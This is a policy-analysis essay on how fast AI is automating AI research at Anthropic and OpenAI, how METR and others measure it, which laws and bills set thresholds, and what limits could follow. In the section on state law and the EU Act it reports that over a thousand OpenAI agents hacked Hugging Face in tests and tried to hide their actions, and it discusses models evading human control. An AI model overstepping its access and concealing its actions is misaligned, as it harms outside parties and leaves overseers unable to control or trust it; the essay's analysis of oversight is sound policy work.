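One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it was due to AI, and some of the evidence METR used to choose between the explanations is redacted.

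Progress in Anthropic's models roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes a cause that has little to do with automation. OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents for that speedup, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change at the time, so perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later.

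This is a serious objection to the 80% figure. OpenAI's progress stayed at its new, faster rate after 2024, so a lasting doubling doesn't require AI to be doing the research. Nostalgebraist's explanation will look better if Anthropic's pace now levels off at about twice the old rate, while automation will be the more natural explanation if it keeps rising. METR may already have evidence that distinguishes the two, but it isn't public.

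Computing power for experiments is another possible cause of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but researchers also need chips to try out their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to buy them more chips. He calculates that accounting for these extra chips brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

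Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli also uses, shows how this can happen. If research produces two thirds of AI progress, doubling overall progress requires research to go 2.5 times as fast. Suppose Anthropic achieved this by using AI to make its staff 2.5 times as fast and giving them 2.5 times as much computing power for experiments. The faster staff alone would have sped up research about 1.66 times and overall progress about 1.44 times, so AI would account for 44% of the doubling. The extra computing power alone would account for 34%. The remaining 22% comes from having both, and there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

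AI's share of the speedup also depends on why Anthropic bought the chips. If it bought them because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI indirectly caused that part of the speedup too. Anthropic's threshold requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and 44% would probably be enough. A regulator deciding whether to restrict AI agents or chips would need a better estimate of AI's share.

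### Had the models of July already crossed?

Alongside its assessment, METR published a review of what Anthropic's August risk report said about automated research. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low, and a company can make much faster progress before it has a model that could cause a disaster.

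In its public report, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, METR also read a confidential version, which was less definite. The central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since a reader of the public version could have thought that Anthropic was comfortably below its threshold.

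It is still reasonable to think the July models had not crossed the threshold. The threshold concerns overall capabilities, while the index measures performance on well-specified tasks. The threshold also requires Anthropic to double the fastest rate of progress it had sustained before AI contributed much, whereas METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR noted that a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger. If the best sustained rate was 15% above the average for the period, a ratio of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.65.

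Cotra (2026), by contrast, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, because METR found that progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects, so a company that is just below double and still speeding up can cross the threshold based on its forecasts.

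In a securities filing that week, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and later in November it decided that it had. The remaining dispute is about when Anthropic crossed the threshold. The difference between July and November matters because, if a response takes six months to organise, those four months are most of the time available.

Much of this dispute comes from the lack of a standard of proof. Because the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 contains 2, Anthropic has crossed the threshold if a doubling only has to be plausible. It is just short if the best estimate has to reach 2, and far short if the whole interval has to lie above 2. A plausible doubling should be enough to trigger extra tests, since false alarms would do little harm. Officials might reasonably ask for stronger evidence before stopping a company's research.

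Anthropic's other threshold, AI that could replace its whole research staff, is further away. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. But researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that such contributions could come soon. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

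### Staff opinions and controlled experiments

Companies can also ask their researchers how much AI helps them. METR criticized this kind of evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answers and question framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It recommended more detailed response options and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning.

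Controlled experiments can measure how AI affects the speed of work without relying on opinions. Researchers randomly allow AI on some tasks and forbid it on others, then compare how long the tasks take. METR did this with experienced open-source programmers in early 2025 and found that they took about 20% longer with AI, even though they believed it had made them faster.

METR started a larger experiment in August 2025, but more and more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. If the people who benefit most from AI stay away, the experiment underestimates the benefits. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who was willing to join, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. The experiment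 will probably get harder to run as AI tools improve, which is also when its results will matter more.

The remaining evidence is opinion, which has become much more enthusiastic. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Taken strictly, this would be an extraordinary claim. In his Redwood Research article, Greenblatt's test for a fourfold speedup was whether Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings. In April, he thought even a fourfold speedup was very unlikely.

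By his formula, a twelvefold speedup makes progress about 2.9 times as fast, which is at the top of METR's range. In reverse, the formula gives how much faster the staff would need to be for each of METR's estimates, if AI caused 80% of the acceleration and computing power for experiments grew no faster than before.

| METR's analysis | Progress compared with the earlier rate | Staff speedup needed |
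|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Main analysis | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 8.7 |

By this calculation, METR's main estimate requires far less than a twelvefold speedup. Cotra argues that the two figures may still be consistent. Doubling overall progress requires research to go two to three times as fast. If computing power and labour matter about equally, the labour speedup is the square of the research speedup, so staff have to work four to nine times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months staff need an even larger speedup to keep the same pace. Cotra guesses that the labour speedup needed today is about tenfold.

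The agreement between 10 and 12 deserves limited weight, because Cotra considers much larger or smaller values plausible and METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Her argument still explains why researchers could feel that their work had changed completely when the company's progress had only doubled. It also suggests that a threshold based on productivity would be reached much earlier than one based on progress.

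### How much of the research AI does

OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on the work their AI systems do, and these figures are closer to daily research than benchmarks are. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI looked at research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Its agents completed an estimated 46% of these without help in October, up from 23% in March.

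The average combines very different success rates. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. A company can automate much of the first kind of work and still have to wait for people to do the second. This is one reason a completion rate can double while progress increases by much less.

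Completion rates also depend on which tasks people give the agents. Suppose agents succeed on 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and staff give them 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones. The agents complete 52 out of 100. Later they improve to 70% and 30%, and staff respond by giving them 30 easy tasks and 70 hard ones. The agents now complete only 42, although they have become better at both kinds. OpenAI's restriction to tasks of two to four hours removes part of this problem, but two tasks of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty.

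In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, so the result would be affected if those models applied the wrong standard for what counts as leading. Still, the same method produced the February figure, and it would take a big change in the raters' standards to explain the whole increase.

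The 26% figure is also a poor measure of how much faster research has become. If it were a share of the time that people used to need, and Claude did its part instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so research would be at most about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Any larger speedup would have to come from AI helping with the work that people still lead. That fits METR's account of Anthropic, where AI mostly helps people do research.

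Counts of code have risen faster than the other measures but are the least useful. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports that in the third quarter they contributed over 45 times as much per day as in 2024. Under Kwa's square-root rule, 45 times as much code would mean that researchers were about 6.7 times as productive. But the rule assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is unlikely after such a steep rise in quantity. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed about his assumptions even when the multiple was eight.

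It is better to check whether the code does what people wanted. Tom's Hardware reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded 76% of the time on its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. This is a real gain in ability, but we can't infer from it how much sooner the next model will be ready.

### Pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss, measured on its own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how far its predictions are from the real text. METR calculated from the record that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, November 2026).

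This is more surprising than it looks from the number alone, because the decline should normally slow down. For example, if each tenfold increase in training compute removed a fifth of the loss that better models can still remove, that part of the loss would fall from 1 to 0.8, then 0.64, then about 0.51. The reductions would be 0.2, 0.16 and about 0.13, so a company whose computing power grows at a steady rate should see shrinking gains.

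Loss has some advantages over benchmarks. Companies can measure it before they finish a model, and it can keep improving after models answer nearly every benchmark question correctly. But a given drop in loss doesn't always bring the same gain in useful ability, and pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns in later training. A much larger training run could also lower the loss without any help from automated researchers.

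The sevenfold speedup in the loss data exceeds the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's threshold, but it does not show that OpenAI has crossed that threshold, which depends on how long it takes to make a generation's worth of improvement. If that improvement comes partly from later training, it could be speeding up by much less than sevenfold. The loss data are still a good reason for OpenAI to invite the kind of study that METR did at Anthropic.

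### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. An analysis of METR's 2026 update, *METR Time Horizons*, found that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. At the newer rate, horizons double every 3.6 months, about 2.1 times as often as before. That ratio is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic.

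The resemblance is misleading, because horizons began growing faster in 2024, before AI could do much research. The analysis attributes the faster growth to companies using more computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. It predicts slower growth once that training takes up a large part of their budgets. Under a rule with a baseline from before 2024, gains from a new training method could therefore be mistaken for the effects of automated research. With a baseline from 2025, the same data might show no acceleration.

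Time horizons are more reliable for measuring growth than for measuring ability at a given moment. METR has to estimate how long people take on each task, sometimes from only a few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) allowed for errors in these estimates in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons, however, could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For example, a capability threshold of one week's work could apply to a model whose true horizon was anywhere from about two working days to more than two weeks. A threshold on growth would largely avoid this problem, unless METR used stronger programmers to time the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time too.

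### Why the measures disagree

The recent change ranges from 1.1 times to more than 45 times across these indicators, and averaging them would be a mistake because they measure different stages of research. Code is an early input. Staff turn some of it into experiments, a few experiments lead to better training methods, and those methods reach a finished model months later. If AI suddenly improved at programming, the amount of code would jump at once, but the index would rise only after the company had trained a model using the results. A large gap between growth in code and growth in the index might mean that most of the extra code is worthless, or that a further acceleration is coming.

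Combining companies' revenues can also create an apparent acceleration. Revenue is a rough sign of how useful AI has become. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the leading companies' total revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth would have risen towards tenfold as Anthropic's share increased, even if neither company had sped up.

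Something similar can happen with Epoch AI's public index when analysts plot only the best model from any company. The line follows OpenAI's models while OpenAI leads and Anthropic's models after Anthropic overtakes it, so the line can bend when the leader changes. The index also leaves out companies' unreleased models, which METR needed to tell a lasting change from a single jump.

Benchmarks also become less sensitive as models improve. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, with the best models scoring close to full marks, so the recent slope of the index depends more and more on a few newer tests.

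### What nobody is tracking in public

All of these measures concern how much AI contributes or how fast capabilities improve, so they would not reveal whether safety research is keeping up. If AI made capabilities research three times as fast and safety research only 1.5 times as fast, the index would look the same as if both had tripled. METR would have had one relevant figure if Anthropic had not dropped its check of how it divides its computing power.

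Spending on AI could show automation that benchmarks miss. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices. Comparing such figures with salaries over several years would show whether companies were using AI to replace people's work or add to it. Records of how researchers spend their time would also help. For example, a researcher who has moved from writing code to reviewing it may be just as busy, but could become the bottleneck.

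The most serious gap is in oversight, which companies could test by planting known flaws in AI-written changes and counting how many their reviewers find. If reviewers caught 45 of 50 flaws in January and 30 of 50 in June, people would be losing track of the research. This doesn't depend on speed alone, since a company could lose track when progress is 1.4 times as fast as before, or still be reviewing carefully when it is three times as fast.

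## Where do laws and bills draw the line?

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on advanced AI that mostly make companies assess risks, publish safety policies and report accidents. None of these laws limits how fast a company may automate its research. Bills in the US Congress would go further, but *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. The White House has relied on a voluntary accord that AI executives signed with President Trump on 29 September. Any federal bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, will lapse.

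Many of the numbers in these laws and bills only determine who has to comply. The FRONTIER Act, for example, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, but training one doesn't by itself require a company to stop anything. Restrictions depend on a separate trigger, such as a finding that a model could soon cause a disaster.

| Law or bill | What it covers | Trigger | Who judges | What must follow | Status, December 2026 |
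|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (US) | Developers with federal testing agreements | A request from officials | Federal testers | Disclose AI's part in building the model | Introduced in August |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (US) | Models that the Commerce Department designates | Listed events, including evidence that a model can speed up AI research | The developer, at first | Report within seven days | Sent to committee in June |
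| FRONTIER Act (US), July text | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Obey an order restricting the model | Sent to committee in July; since revised |
| MONITOR Act (US) | Advanced models | Plan to release a model | New Commerce regulator | Wait for approval | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Frontier models | Danger from a model, or possibly fast progress | New Commerce regulator | Accept evaluation and any limits | Discussion draft |
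| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Superintelligence and its "precursors" | Developing either | Prosecutors and courts | Stop | Introduced in September |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Systems that could overpower human authorities, and precursors | Developing a superintelligent system | Prosecutors and courts | Stop | Introduced; very unlikely to pass |
| SB 27 (California) | Developers that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research | None for the main limits, which start on a fixed date | State attorney general | Cap research computing and delay internal use | Introduced on 8 December |
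| SB 53 (California) | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Mostly company size, release and incidents | The developer; the attorney general enforces | Publish a safety policy and report incidents | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same | The developer; the state enforces | Much the same | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Mainly placing a model on the EU market | European Commission | Assess and reduce risks; report incidents | In force |

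### Bills that would only watch or report

The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, is the mildest of the federal bills and has no threshold. Sponsored by Democrat George Whitesides and Republican Pat Harrigan, it would change the agreements under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release. Officials could sign an agreement only if the company promised to disclose, on request, how much AI systems had helped build the model. The company might have to hand over figures it already keeps, or estimate how much of the work AI did without human review and explain its method. The tests would also have to cover the model's ability to do AI research.

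In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the Office of Rep. George Whitesides presents the bill as a direct response to "Pacing the Frontier". The bill would fill a gap, but only for companies that agree to federal testing. A company that dislikes the disclosure terms could refuse the agreement, and officials could not offer it an easier one, so they might end up knowing less about that company than they do today. IFP, the think tank that published Fist and colleagues' report, recommends that Congress legislate for transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research. Such a law wouldn't depend on testing agreements.

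The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June, comes closer to a threshold. Developers would have seven days to report certain events, including evidence that a model, "when unprompted", has shown that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. They would have to report such evidence only if they know or reasonably believe that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. The Commerce Secretary would decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. Fines could reach $2 million for each day of a continuing violation.

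The word "unprompted" could keep the trigger from applying in most cases. A research agent normally starts work because an engineer tells it to, so a company could argue that nothing its agents do is unprompted. Officials could reply that an agent acts unprompted if it develops a new training method when the engineer asked only for faster training code. The bill doesn't settle this, so the Secretary would have to do so in guidelines or regulations.

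Moran's bill deals sensibly with companies' temptation to hide small accidents. Companies would also have to report accidents that they avoided by luck. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty. But governments could not use the reports to regulate the company either. They could still act on a report to prevent a risk to public safety, so there could be a long argument about whether an order to slow down research is prevention or regulation.

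### Bills that could restrict research

The federal bill with the most detailed emergency powers is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The largest developers would have to hire federally licensed private inspectors, who would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of finding it.

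The definition of catastrophic risk covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping someone make or release a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control. Fast research alone does not qualify, so a company could make five years' progress in one year and avoid an emergency order until such an incident was impending. By then, hospitals and power companies might have lost most of their time to prepare.

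Inspectors would judge safeguards by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The principle is reasonable, but applying it would require private firms to estimate probabilities that Anterola and colleagues think nobody can yet model for automated research.

Officials could raise the 10²⁶ figure by regulation but could not lower it, which is odd because AI developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. If algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year, the figure Anthropic once used, the time until a tenth of the computing power is enough is

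$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 2.8} \approx 2.2 \text{ years}$$

If automated research doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, this would take only about 1.1 years. The biggest companies would probably still train some models above the threshold, but they could do more and more of their research with models below it. The bill's safety policies and emergency orders would not cover those models.

Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the new version as the least prescriptive of three serious federal proposals, with no binding federal safety standards. The July text would have stopped states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting requirements for catastrophic risks. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

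The second proposal, Democratic senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Approval at release comes late for automated research, since a company can use a new model in its laboratory for months before applying for approval.

The SAFE AI Act is the federal proposal closest to a rate-of-progress threshold, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also proposes civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to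 stop dangerous models. The bill's three backers include a Republican, Celeste Maloy.

A limit on capability growth would need an index, a baseline and access to unreleased models. Evaluators inside the companies could help with access. Timing is a bigger problem, because most of the measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, which would be July 2028 if it passed in January 2027. IFP cites estimates by OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders that AI research will be fully automated by 2028.

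The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security similar powers, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The department could order companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous. An order to slow a model would also slow research if it made a company run its research agents less. Congress would have to reconcile this bill with the July FRONTIER Act, which made Commerce's emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

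### A limit without a trigger

California's SB 27, from the state senator Josh Becker, would restrict automated research more directly than any of the federal proposals, and its main limits would apply even without evidence of danger. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits that would start on 1 April 2027. One would cap the share of a developer's computing power that may go to frontier AI research. The other is a waiting period after each change to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During that period the developer could train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety work, but could not use it to automate frontier research. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the waiting period blank.

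An advantage of the waiting period is that it restricts a company more the faster its models improve. If the best models gain 16.4 index points a year, as in Anterola and colleagues' baseline for Anthropic, a three-month wait leaves research agents about 4 points behind the newest model. At five times that pace, they are about 20 points behind. Because the restriction tightens automatically, a regulator wouldn't have to measure acceleration or decide what caused it. But it also applies to companies whose research is harmless.

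Lifland and colleagues advised a co-sponsor of the bill and strongly support it, but they see serious gaps in it. Both limits exempt models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations, and better algorithms may soon make a new small model more useful for research than an old large one. Startups could also use a large developer's newest model to do the research and pass the results back to that developer. Independent checks of how companies divide their computing power would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. However, the state's emergency office could limit the rate of AI progress in other ways from July 2027, so the bill might eventually produce a real threshold too.

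### Bans on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause advanced AI development. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* puts the maximum penalty at 20 years in prison. The bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits.

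The reason for banning precursors is that a law that applied only once someone had built superintelligence would be useless if the system could escape human control. But a precursor is by definition something that less capable systems can have, and some current systems may already have it. Reason magazine makes this objection in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). The objection is particularly serious for a criminal law, because developers need to know in advance whether their work could send someone to prison.

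Sanders describes his target much more narrowly, as "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that can operate independently and beyond human control. No chatbot or coding assistant in ordinary use fits that description. But this answers the objection only for the ban on superintelligence, because the list of precursors has to cover more than that to be useful. Sanders also argues more broadly that it would be irresponsible to let companies continue when their own leaders admit that they are losing control.

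In November, Casar also named a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress, according to the same Reason article. The ban would leave most uses of AI alone, but lawmakers would still have to define recursive self-improvement without covering routine development or leaving companies an easy loophole.

The British bill has a similar difficulty. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill defines a superintelligent system as one that can cause serious damage to national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. This definition sensibly avoids comparing AI with human intelligence. But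 a model that can break into government networks might already be able to "circumvent" an authority, so the bill's scope would depend heavily on how courts read "serious damage".

### How far current law reaches inside a company

Internal deployment matters most here because a company can automate its research with models that the public never sees. California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal deployment, requiring developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their risk assessments. But the state can fine a company only for breaking its published policy, not for writing a weak one.

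State rules on incidents can miss a loss of control that injures nobody. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York definitions of a critical safety incident require actual harm, although they also cover a model deceiving its developer to evade controls. In the July escape, Axios reports, over a thousand OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face and tried to hide their actions. Nobody was hurt, so the loss of control would not count on its own under California's SB 53. The deception might count, but only if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July FRONTIER Act is better on this point because it counts any loss of control of a frontier model.

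Federal law could still override the state rules. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned in June that another federal draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. The politics have shifted since then, at least among the sponsors of the leading bills.

The EU AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk, so their providers must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

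How far these duties apply before release is disputed. The law exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test in which agents hack an outside company arguably counts as that. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

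Those investigations may not settle how the law treats automated research that stays inside the company. Suppose a company uses an unreleased model for six months to design its successor. The law's preamble indicates that a model doesn't count as on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others. Designing the successor seems fairly essential to providing it. The company could reply that the exemption protects exactly this kind of development, and the text partly supports both readings.

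### One company under two definitions

In a hypothetical company, agents run 1,000 experiments a month. People read the results of 50 and approve each of the four large training runs that follow.

The company probably meets the first part of the test in the AI Incident Reporting Act, because its agents automate much of the research. Human approval of the training runs makes no difference, since the test is based on what the model can do. The company could still avoid reporting if its lawyers showed that the agents acted only on instructions, or that it had no reason to expect serious consequences. If research then became five times as fast, the second claim would be much harder to believe.

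Under the July FRONTIER Act, the same company would face an emergency order only if one of its models presented an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Neither the 950 unread experiments, nor a fivefold speedup, nor ending human approval of training runs would meet that definition, although the company's inspectors might object to the last. If an agent escaped and began attacking hospitals, the Secretary could restrict its use at once, even if research had not sped up.

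The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act wouldn't classify the company, but officials could ask it how much of the work AI does without human review. The answer is 95% if the company counts experiments, zero if it counts large training runs, and 28.5% if it measures by computing power, assuming the experiments split 30% of that power equally and the training runs use the rest. The company would choose which figure to report, though officials could also make it explain how it calculated that figure.

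## What would happen once a threshold was crossed?

A company that crosses a threshold could face, roughly from mildest to strictest, extra tests or closer review, a waiting period before new models may help with research, a cap on the computing power used for research, a transfer of chips and staff to other work, or a complete halt. The stricter options are more burdensome and usually gain more time. But holding up one step of the research for six weeks may delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days, because the other steps continue.

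### Review and waiting periods

Under closer review, more people check the research and the models it produces before the company relies on them. Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as its employees.

Reviewing agents' work takes little effort when they make few changes. In the earlier example, agents make 800 changes a month to a company's training code and people read 100 of them. To read them all, the company would need eight times as many reviewers, or it would have to limit the agents to 100 changes a month. A strict review requirement can therefore slow the company's research. If the requirement is lax, 700 changes a month go unread, and hospitals and power companies get no extra time to protect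 themselves.

A waiting period keeps a new model out of research for a set time. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how this could work. The wait would begin when the company sent an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights. Until it ended, the company could use that version only for safety tests, although it could continue training it. The required wait might be 10 days at first and rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving memory or swarms of agents, take longer to appear.

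The wait gives testers a chance to find a flaw before the model passes it on to a successor. It slows research by less than its full length, because staff can keep using the previous model. If research goes *g* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of *w* days sets it back by

$$\text{delay} = w \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{g}\right)$$

If the new model makes research 20% faster, a 14-day wait sets research back by about 2.3 days and a 60-day wait by 10. If it doubles the speed, the delays are 7 and 30 days. These delays add up over successive models.

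The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the clock only when the company releases the model to the public, as AdamYedidia (2026) explains in *Dwarkesh on public model release*. Patel argues that a company that can't release a model safely certainly shouldn't use it to build the next one. His rule would narrow the gap between what a company's staff can use and what everyone else can, but the argument doesn't always hold. A model with detailed knowledge of virology could be dangerous to release but fairly harmless when used to debug training code.

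### Capping research compute

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to making AI more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%, the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the computing power used for safety research and for monitoring misuse nearly triples.

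By Greenblatt's formula, cutting the computing power for experiments from 66% to 20% of the total would slow research to about 58% of its previous speed, if the staff got as much done as before. They would probably get less done, because the AI agents that assist them use the same chips.

The slowdown would also wear off. If the company's total computing power triples every year, then after about 13 months 20% of the total will exceed what 66% was when the cap took effect, and research compute will keep growing as fast as it used to. A lasting slowdown would require regulators to keep lowering the cap. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives that, in that case, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. But the derivation assumes that better software can't produce runaway progress on its own, and people who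 worry about automated research often fear that it can.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine a cap with a waiting period. The cap slows research immediately, while the wait has more effect later, when each new model speeds up research by more.

### The Institute for Progress's plan

A cap frees chips, and somebody has to decide what to do with them. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to work this out in advance, with public input from AI companies in the US and abroad, chipmakers, and evaluators such as METR. Its guidelines would contain risk thresholds and if-then commitments, in which reaching a stated capability or level of risk triggers a stated action. They would also specify:

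- how much human oversight automated research needs, and how to monitor the agents that do it;
- which alignment and security techniques companies should prefer;
- which lines of capability research carry less risk;
- how to divide resources between capabilities and keeping models under control;
- how to move researchers and chips without ruining the companies commercially.

Nobody would have to follow the guidelines exactly. IFP expects most of the benefit to come from making officials and companies plan for the "day after" explosive growth in capabilities.

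If a company crossed a risk threshold, officials and the company would consider moving resources to safety research, wider use of existing AI, and society's resilience to AI-driven disruption. Wider use could mean serving more customers or building scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. IFP's ideas for resilience include using AI to patch flaws in open-source software and running an $80 million-a-year warning system for new pathogens.

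Resilience work could also let research go faster. In the earlier example, hospitals have twelve months' warning and need nine. If better tools cut the nine months to six, research could go twice as fast, instead of only a third faster, before hospitals ran out of time. IFP similarly argues that resilience could raise the threshold at which pacing becomes necessary.

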